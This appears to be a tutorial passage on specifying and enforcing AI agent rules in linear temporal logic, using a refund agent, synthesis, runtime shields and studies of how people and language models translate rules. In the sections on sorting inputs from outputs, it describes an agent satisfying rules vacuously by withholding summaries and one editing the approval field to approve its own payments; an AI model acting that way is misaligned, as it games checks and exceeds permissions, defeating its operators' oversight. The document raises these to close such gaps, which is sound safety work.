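# Specifying safe behaviour for AI systems in temporal logic: inputs, outputs and the guarantees a controller can offer

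## Temporal logic and the systems it describes

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about the order of events. An LTL formula is true or false of a sequence of situations, rather than of a single situation as in ordinary logic, so it can express a rule such as "the agent issues no refund before a manager approves it". Engineers have long used LTL to specify circuits, communication protocols and operating systems. Researchers in AI safety now use it to state what a learned agent must never do, or must eventually do, in terms precise enough for a computer to check.

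### Reactive systems and traces

Many programs read some data, compute a result and stop, and their correctness is a relation between input and output. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, pointed out that this description does not fit operating systems and similar programs, which answer requests for as long as they run and normally do not halt. Such a program, called a reactive system, runs in a loop. At every step it reads an input and produces an output, which may affect what it reads next.

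Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for an online shop. At each step it reads whatever has arrived, perhaps a customer's message or a manager's decision, and then replies, pays or waits. The *controller* is whatever chooses these actions, in this case the agent. The *environment* is everything that determines what the controller reads, including customers, managers and the shop's other software. Logic describes each step with *propositions*, statements that are true or false at that step. This example starts with three: `request` (a customer asks for a refund now), `approve` (a manager approves it now) and `refund` (the agent issues it now). The propositions `request` and `approve` are *inputs* because the environment determines them, and `refund` is an *output* because the agent determines it.

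A *trace* is the record of one run. It lists, for each step, the set of propositions that were true. One refund case might leave this trace:

| Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 and every later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {request} | { } | {approve} | {refund} | { } |

In one example trace, the customer asks, nothing happens for one step, the manager approves, the agent pays, and nothing further happens. The last entry repeats forever because linear temporal logic (LTL) was originally defined only over infinite traces.

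Mathematically, a controller is a function from the inputs received so far to the outputs of the present step. As Walukiewicz remarks in *Synthesis with finite automata*, this covers every physical device that bases its outputs on the history of its inputs, and it excludes any device that looks ahead. Conventions differ on whether the environment or the system moves first in each step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the environment moves first, so the controller receives the current input before it chooses an output. In *Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments* (Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues), the system normally moves first. An agent that moves first cannot react to an approval until the following step.

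### The operators of LTL

A formula holds of a trace if it holds at step 0. A proposition holds at a step if it belongs to that step's set, and the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) have their usual meaning within a step. Five other operators can refer to other steps. The right-hand column shows whether an example formula holds at step 0 of the trace above.

| Formula | Holds at step *i* if | Example |
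|---|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ holds at step *i* + 1 | X approve: false, because step 1 is empty |
| G φ ("always") | φ holds at step *i* and at every later step | G ¬(request ∧ refund): true, because no step contains both |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ holds at step *i* or at some later step | F refund: true, because of step 3 |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ holds at some step *j* ≥ *i*, and φ holds at every step from *i* to *j* − 1 | ¬refund U approve: true, because approval comes at step 2 and steps 0 and 1 contain no refund |
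| φ W ψ ("weak until") | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds at step *i* and at every later step | ¬refund W approve: true, for the same reason |

U and W differ when the awaited event never happens. If the customer makes a request and the manager never answers, the trace is {request} followed by empty steps forever. Then ¬refund U approve is false because U requires an approval, while ¬refund W approve is true because the agent never issues a refund.

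Operators can be nested, and a nested formula is read from the inside out. In G(approve → X refund), X refund holds at a step if a refund follows one step later. The implication holds at any step without an approval, and also at step 2, where a refund follows the approval. G requires the implication to hold at every step, so the whole formula is true of the example trace.

### Finite traces

A help desk may run indefinitely, but a single refund case ends. The logic has a version for such finite traces, LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi examine closely in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The syntax is the same, but "later" now extends only to the last step, which considerably changes the meaning of some formulas.

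In De Giacomo and Vardi's semantics for finite traces, X φ requires a next step to exist. It is therefore false at the last step whatever φ is, and ¬X true holds only there. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) follows the same convention. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023), which defines a file format for synthesis tools, instead treats plain X as a "weak next" that holds automatically at the last step, and writes the stricter operator as X[!]. If a case closes at the moment of approval, the trace violates G(approve → X refund) under De Giacomo and Vardi's reading but satisfies it under the TLSF reading. Anyone who moves a formula between tools has to check which X each one implements.

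Combinations of G and F can lose their usual meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F refund requires infinitely many refunds. On a finite trace, it requires only a refund at the last step, because no later step exists to satisfy F refund. F G refund then has the same meaning. If the example trace stops after step 3, G F refund is true, but if the agent adds a closing step to say goodbye, the formula becomes false. A connective between the two operators prevents this loss of meaning. For example, G(request → F refund) still requires a refund after every request, before the case ends.

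### Safety and liveness

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished safety rules, under which something bad never happens, from liveness rules, under which something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both exactly, using finite prefixes of infinite traces. P denotes the set of traces that a rule permits.

- P is a *safety property* if every trace outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
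- P is a *liveness property* if every finite prefix has at least one continuation that lies in P.

The rule ¬refund W approve is a safety property. Any trace that violates it contains a refund with no approval at or before that step, and no later step can undo this. G(request → F refund) is a liveness property because, however long a customer has waited, a refund at the next step can still satisfy the request. The "bad thing" in a safety property must occur at an identifiable moment, whereas Alpern and Schneider allow the "good thing" in a liveness property to be an endless series, such as a process making progress infinitely often.

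A finite prefix can refute a safety property but never a liveness property, as both *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explain. A finite prefix can also confirm a co-safety property, such as F refund, which is satisfied as soon as one refund occurs. No finite prefix can confirm or refute G(request → F refund), because a customer who is still waiting may yet get a refund, and a customer who got one may be followed by another who never does.

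Many rules combine safety and liveness. The strong version of the approval rule, ¬refund U approve, forbids a refund before approval and also requires the approval to come. It is equivalent to (¬refund W approve) ∧ F approve, the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the conjunction of a safety property S and a liveness property L. Their proof is topological, but the construction can be described in words. S contains every trace whose prefixes all have a continuation in P. It is a safety property because any trace outside S has a prefix with no continuation in P. L contains every trace in P and every trace outside S. It is a liveness property because every prefix has a continuation in L. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L, and if it has none, all its continuations lie outside S and therefore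 in L. The traces in both S and L are exactly those in P.

Combining two safety properties gives another safety property, but combining two liveness properties doesn't always give a liveness property, because the two may contradict each other. For example, "from some point on, the account stays open" and "from some point on, the account stays closed" can each still come true after any prefix, but no trace satisfies both.

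A safety property can never require that something happens, so an agent that never issues a refund satisfies ¬refund W approve on every possible trace, along with any other rule that only forbids refunds under certain conditions. Such an agent is compliant but useless to the shop. Adding a liveness rule excludes pure idleness but does not by itself produce sensible behaviour. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* gives the example of an arbiter, a circuit that must eventually grant each of two clients' requests and must never grant both at once. A circuit that ignores the requests and alternates between the clients meets this specification.

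Doing nothing satisfies a safety rule only if the environment cannot cause the bad event on its own. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car heading for a cliff, which will go over unless it brakes long before the edge.

### Verification, synthesis and enforcement

The same formula can be used in three ways. *Verification* checks whether every trace that a finished controller can produce satisfies the formula. The usual method, model checking, searches systematically for a trace that the controller allows and the formula forbids. For the refund agent, this would mean analysing its program, or a faithful model of it, and showing that no sequence of messages leads to an early payment.

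*Synthesis* uses an algorithm to construct a controller from the formula and a list of inputs and outputs, such that the controller satisfies the formula whatever the inputs. If no such controller exists, the algorithm reports that the specification is not realizable. A synthesized controller is correct by construction, so it needs no separate verification against the formula. However, synthesis can be computationally demanding. Model checking for LTL requires memory polynomial in the size of the problem, according to Finkbeiner, whereas the standard approach to synthesis constructs an automaton whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

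*Enforcement* takes place while the system runs. A separate component reads the trace and steps in when the controller is about to break the rule. For the refund agent, it could sit between the agent and the payment system and hold back any payment without an approval. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues built for learning agents works this way. It does not depend on how the agent makes its choices, which makes the approach attractive when the agent is a neural network that nobody can fully analyse.

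### From circuits to learned agents

The synthesis problem is older than the logic. Alonzo Church, an American logician, posed it in a 1957 talk, published as *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis* (1960), and returned to it in a 1962 lecture that later work often cites instead. He wanted an algorithm to turn a specification into a device that reads an endless stream of bits and answers each bit before reading the next. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game between the system and its environment, but their method started from a richer logic, for which the running time grows beyond any fixed tower of exponentials. In 1977 Pnueli adapted a logic of tenses to reasoning about programs, and in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989) Pnueli and Rosner combined the two lines of work by synthesising systems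 from LTL specifications. Practical tools followed from the mid-2000s, at first mostly for hardware. In 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues applied an earlier proposal by Bloem and others for enforcing safety rules at run time to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error.

### Formulas and guarantees

The definition of LTL does not distinguish inputs from outputs. F refund and F approve have the same form, and each is true of a trace if the proposition it names occurs at some step. What the agent can guarantee, however, depends on which propositions it controls. It can guarantee F refund by paying at once, but it cannot guarantee F approve, because the manager may never approve.

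For this reason a synthesis problem needs more than a formula. *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) lists both a specification of behaviour and an interface specification, which identifies the input and output variables. Spot's *ltlsynt*, a current program for synthesising controllers, also requires a set of inputs, a set of outputs and a formula over both. Kupferman and colleagues distinguish the two sets by quantifying outputs existentially and inputs universally, so there must be some way of choosing the outputs that satisfies the formula for all inputs.

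The controller must also choose each output without knowing later inputs. Walukiewicz stresses that, for this reason, it is not enough for every input sequence to have some good output sequence. Kupferman and colleagues give a formula that no controller can guarantee because of this restriction. In the refund setting it becomes G(refund ↔ X approve), which means that the agent pays a refund at a step if and only if the manager approves at the next one. Matching refunds exist for any complete record of the manager's decisions, but the agent has to choose before seeing the next decision. A manager who then does the opposite of what the agent's choice requires will break the rule at the first attempt.

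The approval rule can be written as ¬refund U approve or ¬refund W approve. The two formulas agree on every trace where the manager eventually approves, but an agent can guarantee only the W version, by withholding refunds until it reads an approval. The U version also requires F approve, and the manager decides whether to approve.

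## Deciding what the agent controls: sorting inputs from outputs

The engineer must supply the lists of inputs and outputs. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* makes these lists the only compulsory entries in the main section of a specification, and no proposition may appear on both. A synthesis tool cannot check whether the lists match the real system, so a mistake in them can invalidate the guarantee without warning.

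### Assigning each proposition to a side

An engineer can sort the propositions as follows.

1. List the events and conditions that the rule mentions, and any others that its purpose depends on. "No refund before a manager approves" mentions a refund and an approval, but a shop that wants customers to get their money also cares what the bank does.
2. Tie each proposition to something a program can check at every step, such as a tool call, an incoming message or a sensor reading.
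3. Ask whether the controller can make the proposition true at any step, and can equally keep it false, whatever anyone else does. If it can do both, the proposition is an output. Otherwise it is an input.
4. If the controller decides only part of what a proposition describes, split the proposition in two.
5. State which side moves first within a step.

The test in item 3 is strict because a controller can be any function from the inputs so far to the outputs, so it can set every output to true or false without restriction. If the engineer lists "the bank reports success" as an output, the algorithm may return a controller that sets it to true, which no real agent can do.

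Listing one of the controller's own actions as an input usually does less harm than the reverse. The controller then has to satisfy the formula for every value of that action. If it cannot, the tool reports that the specification is unrealizable, and the engineer looks for the cause.

### The refund agent's variables

The refund agent needs five propositions.

| Proposition | True at a step if | Who decides | Side |
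|---|---|---|---|
| q | a customer requests a refund | the customer | input |
| a | a manager's approval arrives | the manager | input |
| s | the bank reports that the refund succeeded | the bank | input |
| p | the agent issues the refund call | the agent | output |
| m | the agent sends the manager a summary of the case | the agent | output |

The letters q, a and p replace `request`, `approve` and `refund`, so the approval rule is now ¬p W a. Each proposition describes an event at one step, so a is true only at the step when the approval arrives. The five propositions cover a single case. A shop with many open cases needs a separate set for each, or an approval for one customer could release a payment to another.

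### Commands and their effects

Issuing a refund call, receiving the bank's confirmation and the money reaching the customer are different events. The agent decides only whether to issue the call, and the confirmation is an input. No proposition represents the money's arrival, because the agent cannot observe it. The agent's only evidence of it is s, which a sensor error could make wrong.

The same problem arises with robots. *Controller Synthesis for Golog Programs over Finite Domains with Metric Temporal Constraints* (2021) splits each action into a start and a stop. The robot may start driving if it is not doing anything else, but the environment controls when the drive ends. Raman, Piterman and colleagues write in *Timing Semantics for Abstraction and Execution of Synthesized High-Level Robot Control* that most synthesis methods for robots rely on assumptions about when actions finish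 and what may change in the meantime.

Those assumptions can fail. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot carrying a full cup towards a region that empty cups must not enter. The cup becomes empty on the way. The command was fine when the robot started, but completing it would break the rule. Similarly, a manager might withdraw an approval after the agent issues the call but before the bank pays.

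The choice between p (the call) and s (the success report) changes what the agent can guarantee. The agent controls p, so it can guarantee either ¬p W a (no call before approval) or F p (an eventual call). It can guarantee ¬s W a (no success report before approval) only if the bank never reports a success without a call. It cannot guarantee F s (an eventual success report), because the bank may reject every call.

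### Quantities that both sides move

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank with a valve that the agent opens and closes. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The agent therefore influences the water level but does not determine it. The valve setting is an output, the level is an input, and a separate model describes how the level can change under each setting. A shop's bank balance should be treated the same way, since refunds lower it and sales raise it.

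Meng and colleagues divide a robot's inputs into "controllable" and "uncontrollable" ones. The robot changes controllable inputs, such as the position of its base, indirectly by using its skills, but they are still inputs rather than outputs. The position of an obstacle is an uncontrollable input.

A robot's own position can be an input or an output, and Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, model it both ways. In a patrol example, the position is an output, which is simple but assumes that every move succeeds. In a delivery example, the robot outputs only requests to move left, right, up or down, and its position is an input. The specification then includes explicit assumptions that the coordinates follow the requests and that the position never jumps by more than one cell. An engineer can therefore ask what happens when one of these assumptions fails.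 For a corrected version of the delivery specification, the analysis showed that a controller could tolerate one such failure.

A running total of the agent's own refund calls needs no new input, because it depends only on past outputs.

### Events the agent can request or prevent

Sending a summary may prompt the manager to approve, but the manager still decides. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes a similar dependence in an arbiter that must answer two processes' requests for a shared resource. The arbiter's grants depend on a separate access signal, which is an input. If the environment never switches the signal on, the arbiter can never issue a grant, so no controller can promise to answer every request.

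An agent may also be able to prevent an event that it cannot cause. Ehlers and Raman's delivery robot must visit a target area whenever it receives a "moveit" signal, but the specification assumes that the signal comes only after the robot has announced that it is ready. The robot can therefore avoid all deliveries by never making the announcement. Automated analysis gave two signs of this loophole. The controller could tolerate five violated assumptions where the engineer would expect one, and the specification stayed realizable even with "ready" permanently false. Requiring the robot to announce its readiness infinitely often closed the loophole.

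The refund agent could exploit the same kind of gap. Suppose the rule is G(a → F p), which requires a payment after every approval, and managers approve a case only if they have received a summary of it. An agent that never sends a summary never receives an approval, so it satisfies the rule without paying anyone. The proposition a is still an input, because the agent can prevent an approval but cannot produce one. Adding G(q → F m), which requires a summary after every request, closes the gap.

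### Other agents and the end of a case

*Where's Waldo?* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) treats one robot as part of another robot's environment. By the same reasoning, if the shop adds a second AI agent to screen requests for fraud, that agent's verdict is an input to the refund agent, even if the two agents cooperate.

The shop could instead treat both agents as one controller, which would make the verdict an output. Designing them together may allow stronger guarantees, but it is harder. Wiltsche (2018) explains in *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* that synthesising separate controllers that together achieve a common goal is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every instance of the problem.

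Moving the boundary can also turn an output into an input. The refund call is an output of the agent, but it is an input to a component that checks calls before they reach the bank. That component's output is the call it passes on.

On finite traces, either the controller or the environment must also decide when the trace ends. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* gives this decision to the controller, through an extra output called the alive signal. That suits an agent that closes its own cases. If customers can end a case at any moment, the environment decides when the trace ends. The agent can then guarantee G(q → F p) only by paying in the same step as the request, so it can't wait for an approval.

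### An approval record that the agent can write to

Suppose the shop defines a as "the approval field in the case file changes to yes". The shop expects managers to fill it in, but the agent also has permission to edit case files. The agent can therefore make a true at any time, so a is in effect an output. An agent that fills in the field and then pays satisfies ¬p W a, and a program that checks the trace finds no violation. The rule now requires only that the agent edit a file before it pays. Even the strong version, ¬p U a, becomes realizable, because the agent can supply the approval itself.

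The remedy is to change the agent's permissions or the definition of a. The proposition should refer to an event that the agent cannot produce by any route, such as a confirmation from the manager's own login, and the agent must not be able to write or change the record of that event. A customer's message that "the manager has agreed" should not make a true either. If the agent gets approval with a misleading summary, a is still an input because the manager could have refused, although the approval is worth less.

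### How three fields draw the line

Reinforcement learning already separates the agent's actions from the states that the environment returns. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the actions as outputs. A state may contain far more than the rule needs, so an observer function reduces each state to a label, and the labels are the inputs. Three labels are enough for the water tank: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres.

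In robotics, propositions often describe where the robot is. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) uses a labelling function that marks each state of the robot with the propositions true there, such as "in the lab" or "within wifi range". If only the robot's movements can change these propositions, and those movements always succeed, the engineer does not need to separate inputs from outputs. If the surroundings can change too, sensor propositions become inputs and actuator propositions become outputs.

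*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse et al., 2026) describes a mine rover with 36 propositions. Eight are actions, such as taking a sample or holding still, and three are sensor readings that the environment sets: gas, gold and a person nearby. The rule G(person → hold) combines an input with an output. Most of the other propositions are harder to classify. Twenty are locations, which the rover reaches only if its movements succeed. Another is true while the battery is below 30% of capacity, and the battery level depends partly on what the rover does. Three are blasting-deadline clocks, which the rover cannot stop. By the test above, the battery and clock propositions are inputs, and so are the locations unless the engineer assumes that every move succeeds.

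Control engineers often use "input" in the opposite sense, to mean the commands a controller sends to the machine. Schön and colleagues, for example, define a controller as a map from states to inputs. Anyone who takes a specification from that field has to check which meaning applies.

For language-model agents, the boundary between inputs and outputs is the interface with tools and users. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that checks such agents' tool calls. It assigns the calls, their arguments and the number of calls to the agent, and assigns tool results, user messages, permissions and other agents' actions to the environment. In the refund example, p and m are tool calls, q is a user message, and a and s reach the agent as messages or tool results. Permissions are inputs only as long as the agent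 cannot grant them to itself.

### Who moves first

A *Mealy* controller sees the current inputs before it chooses its outputs, whereas a *Moore* controller chooses its outputs before it sees them. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) treats the choice between the two as part of the specification, alongside the formula and the lists of inputs and outputs. The difference is easiest to see with one input r (a request) and one output g (a grant).

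| Formula | Meaning | Mealy | Moore |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(g ↔ r) | grant exactly when there is a request | realizable | unrealizable |
| G(r ↔ X g) | grant at the next step exactly when there is a request now | realizable | realizable |
| G(g ↔ X r) | grant now exactly when there will be a request at the next step | unrealizable | unrealizable |

*Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (Ehlers, 2011) gives the example G(g ↔ r). A Mealy controller satisfies it by copying r to g at every step. A Moore controller has to choose g before it sees r, so the environment can always set r to the opposite value. Either controller can satisfy G(r ↔ X g) by remembering the last request. Neither can satisfy G(g ↔ X r), because that requires predicting the next input, as does the earlier G(refund ↔ X approve).

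*A High-Level LTL Synthesis Format* (2016) gives a rule for converting a Moore specification into an equivalent Mealy one by putting an X before every input. This turns G(g ↔ r) into G(g ↔ X r), so the two failures have the same cause. The reverse conversion puts an X before every output. A Mealy controller can ignore the current input, so it can satisfy any specification that a Moore controller can.

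Tools do not all use the same order. Of the four publicly available LTL synthesis tools that Ehlers surveyed in 2011, Anzu used Mealy semantics, while Lily and Acacia used Moore semantics. An engineer who moved a specification from Anzu to Lily or Acacia, or the other way, without converting it could get a different verdict.

For the refund agent, the order of moves within a step can determine whether it ever pays. Under ¬p W a, a Moore agent can pay one step later than a Mealy agent. The rule G(p → a) is stricter, because it allows a payment only in the same step as an approval. A Mealy agent can still pay under this rule, but a Moore agent has to choose whether to pay before it knows whether an approval will arrive in that step, so it can guarantee the rule only by never paying. The tool would still report that the specification is realizable, since never paying satisfies it.

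A real agent may see some inputs before it acts and others only afterwards. The refund agent can read q and a before it decides on p, but s reports the result of a call, so the agent can read it only after making the call. Alshiekh and colleagues allow for this with a type of controller that chooses its output when only part of the current input is available. Outputs can also differ in timing. Ehlers and Raman analyse a robot that patrols five regions and must turn on its camera exactly when it senses a person. The robot can choose its next region before reading the sensor, but it must read the sensor before setting the camera.

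Both orders simplify what happens in software, where a new event can arrive while the agent is preparing its response. *Synthesis of Run-To-Completion Controllers for Discrete Event Systems* (2020) examines such races. It is sometimes unrealistic to assume that the new event always comes first, because a fast controller can often perform several actions without interruption. But a language model may take seconds to compose a refund call, and the manager could withdraw the approval in that time. A Mealy model assumes that nothing relevant changes between reading the inputs and acting on them. The shop can justify that assumption by having the payment system check the approval again at the moment of payment.

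## Turning a written rule into a formula that means the same

With the propositions sorted, someone has to turn the shop's sentence "no refund without approval" into a formula over them. The sentence has at least two readings. On the first, one approval unlocks every later refund in the case:

¬p W a

On the second, each refund needs a fresh approval:

(¬p W a) ∧ G(p → X(¬p W a))

The first half of the longer formula covers the first refund, and the second half restarts the same rule in the step after every refund. A trace with one approval and two refund calls separates the readings:

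| Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 and every later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | {p} | {p} | { } |

The short formula is true of this trace because the approval comes at step 0. The long one is false because the refund at step 1 requires ¬p W a to hold from step 2 onwards, and at step 2 the agent pays again with no new approval. A shop that sometimes splits a refund into two payments may want the short formula, while a shop worried about duplicate payments wants the long one.

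The long formula also covers cases that the written rule does not mention. If two approvals arrive before the first refund, as in {a}, {a}, {p}, {p}, the formula still forbids the second refund because approvals do not accumulate. A shop that wants them to accumulate needs the rule "never more refunds than approvals so far". LTL can express that rule only if the numbers of approvals and refunds have an upper limit, because otherwise the formula would have to count without bound.

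Under De Giacomo and Vardi's semantics for finite traces, X φ is false at the last step, so a case that closes with an approved refund violates the long formula even if it follows the written rule. The engineer can fix this by replacing X(¬p W a) with ¬X¬(¬p W a), because ¬X¬φ is always true at the last step.

### Common rule shapes

A few shapes recur in most rule sets.

| Shape | Example | Formula |
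|---|---|---|
| Absence | the agent never issues a refund call | G ¬p |
| Precedence | no refund call before an approval | ¬p W a |
| Response | every request leads to a summary, at once or later | G(q → F m) |
| Bounded response | the summary comes within two steps | G(q → (m ∨ X m ∨ X X m)) |
| Count | at most one refund call per case | ¬F(p ∧ X F p) |

Absence rules usually apply only to part of a trace. For example, G(s → G ¬p) forbids refund calls (p) from the moment the bank reports success (s). Unlike plain response, bounded response is a safety property, because a violation is final once the deadline has passed.

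In the traces that Xiao and colleagues use for language-model agents, each step is one action by the agent, and incoming messages and tool results add no steps. An agent that does nothing would therefore never reach a deadline of two steps, even if the customer waits for days. Because a step is not a unit of time, a deadline in hours needs a proposition tied to a clock.

A formula that limits how many times something can happen gets longer as the limit rises. "At most two refund calls" is ¬F(p ∧ X F(p ∧ X F p)), where p means a refund call, and a limit of fifty would need fifty-one nested copies of p. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by keeping a counter outside the formula, so that a comparison such as "the number of refund calls is at most 50" is a single proposition. They treat payment amounts the same way.

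### How well people write and read formulas

Specialists make mistakes in this translation too. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested students taking a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. When translating English sentences into LTL, the students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. Both groups did better at translating formulas into English, where the students got 23–24% wrong and the researchers 15%.

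When writing formulas, students most often made the mistake of leaving out a G. Without it, the response rule becomes q → F m, which covers only a request at step 0 and lets the agent ignore every later one. Many students also read U as W. They might then write the approval rule as ¬p U a, which requires an approval that the agent cannot guarantee. Other students thought that x U y requires x to stop when y starts. Under that reading, ¬p U a would require the agent to pay at the moment of approval. In slides about a tutoring tool, *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) shows this reading beside the correct one.

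Some of the wrong answers were reasonable. The phrase "Blue will turn on" can mean "blue is on now or later", which was the expected answer, but it can also mean that the light must be off at the start, as several students required.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, included attendees of a symposium on finite-trace logic, many of them experts. They made errors in 34% of the formulas they wrote. Students on an embedded systems course, who were new to temporal logic, gave wrong answers to 63–66% of a different set of LTL questions.

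Judging a finished specification is a separate skill. Two experiments tested it with signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical quantities and time windows to the operators of LTL. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for one team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win (making it "valid"), some plan that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. They leaned towards "valid", and when a specification allowed a loss they were wrong more often than right. Showing the specification as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

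In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether drawing example routes before answering would help participants, with or without automatic feedback on whether the routes met the specification. The 55 participants averaged 65% accuracy, and the three groups (no drawing, drawing, and drawing with feedback) did not differ significantly. The rise from 45% is hard to interpret because this experiment offered two answers instead of three, so a guess was more likely to be right.

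These specifications were much longer than the approval rule, at up to 97 symbols in the second experiment. People have done better on simpler tasks. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used a structured interface to compose and interpret LTLf queries about an agent's behaviour, and they exceeded the study's success threshold on every question. A good interface may therefore help people with single queries, but a reviewer's approval of a long specification is not strong evidence that it is right.

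### How well language models translate rules

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of safety methods for language-model agents, calls specification the bottleneck. It cites a benchmark from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English were semantically correct. Those translations were into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), not LTL. The PDDL problems tested list objects, a starting situation and a goal, such as stacking all the blocks in one tower, but do not state rules about the order of events.

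The lower figure is for GPT-4o without extra training. A parser accepted 96.1% of its problem descriptions and a planner could solve 94.4% of them, but most of the solvable ones did not describe the problem in the text. The higher figure is for Gemma 2 27B after fine-tuning. Many errors came from adding object types that the planning domain did not use, a mistake that has no equivalent in LTL. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how well a current model would translate the approval rule.

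Results for LTL itself vary enormously.

- Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a translator on more than 200,000 pairs of requirements and formulas. Of its outputs, 86% passed a check that they were neither contradictory nor trivially true, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula.
- In *LTLGuard* (2026), the small model Mistral-7B went from 7.1% to 40.0% correct when the system restricted it to valid syntax and supplied relevant examples.
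- *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports exact matches of about 95% on academic benchmarks, whose formulas are short and regular.

The best evidence on general-purpose models comes from *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026). The researchers gave six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 15 requirements from real software documents, with two worked examples in the prompt. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. They concluded that general-purpose models translate well enough, without special training, to be useful assistants in a partly automated process. Newer models have since overtaken these six and may well do better.

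Part of the spread comes from the scoring. An exact match rejects a correct formula written with different symbols, so *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses Spot to test whether two formulas are true of exactly the same traces. This test still treats the reference as the only right answer. If the reference for "no refund without approval" were the long formula, a model that wrote ¬p W a would score zero for a defensible reading. For this reason, Newcomb and Ochoa used their own formulas only as guides. A stronger model cannot remove the ambiguity, because the sentence does not contain the missing information, so someone has to ask the shop what it meant.

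### Asking about example traces

Given the two candidate formulas, a program can compute the trace {a}, {p}, {p}, which only one of them allows. The shop's manager can then say, without reading any logic, whether one approval followed by two payments is acceptable, and the answer eliminates one candidate.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that finds the intended formula by asking the user about example traces. The program lists every LTLf formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the user's answers so far. It then picks two of these formulas and a trace that satisfies only one of them, asks the user to accept or reject the trace, and discards every formula that conflicts with the answer. In one example, the intended rule for a delivery robot is that a delivery follows every pickup, with no second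 pickup in between. Another candidate formula requires only the later delivery. The trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} satisfies this candidate but breaks the intended rule, so the program discards the candidate when the user rejects the trace. The program found the rule after 16 labelled traces with a hint in English, and after 20 without one.

The program found the right formula for all 36 targets when it compared all the candidates. There were as many as 5.1 million candidates, and it needed an average of 6.2 answers beyond an initial sample of ten traces. The tests used a simulated user that labelled every trace correctly. A real manager who mislabels one trace would permanently eliminate the intended formula, and the search also fails if that formula is too large for the list or needs a proposition that nobody defined. Still, this method is easier for people than the task Hurley and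 colleagues set, because the program finds the revealing example that their participants had to find themselves.

The errors that raters can catch depend on which traces they see. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates passages of a driving code, averaging 273 words, into LTLf. Its developers found it too slow to compare formulas with the text directly, so raters checked whether a shortest trace that violated each formula also violated the text. If it did not, the formula was wrong. This test catches formulas that forbid too much, but it can miss ones that allow too much. The shortest violation of ¬p W a is a single step with a refund and no approval. That step breaks the rule on either reading, so the test would pass ¬p W a even if the shop wanted a new approval for each refund. To catch that error, a rater has to see traces that the formula accepts.

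### Translating the formula back into English

A tool can also turn the formula back into a sentence for the shop to compare with its original. Quansah and Bonnah use an intermediate language with a fixed phrase for each operator, so ¬p W a becomes "not p weakly until a". That wording is faithful but little help to anyone who does not know what "weakly until" means. A neural network in their system also writes a freer explanation in the domain's vocabulary, which is easier to read but may introduce errors. If a single model writes both the formula and the explanation, the explanation may match the original sentence even when the formula is wrong.

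English text did not help participants in the experiment by Siu and colleagues, so explaining a formula in English may not help either. An explanation that works through a case ("after one approval, the agent may pay any number of times") is more likely to expose the problem than one that replaces each symbol with a word.

### Satisfiability, vacuity and consistency

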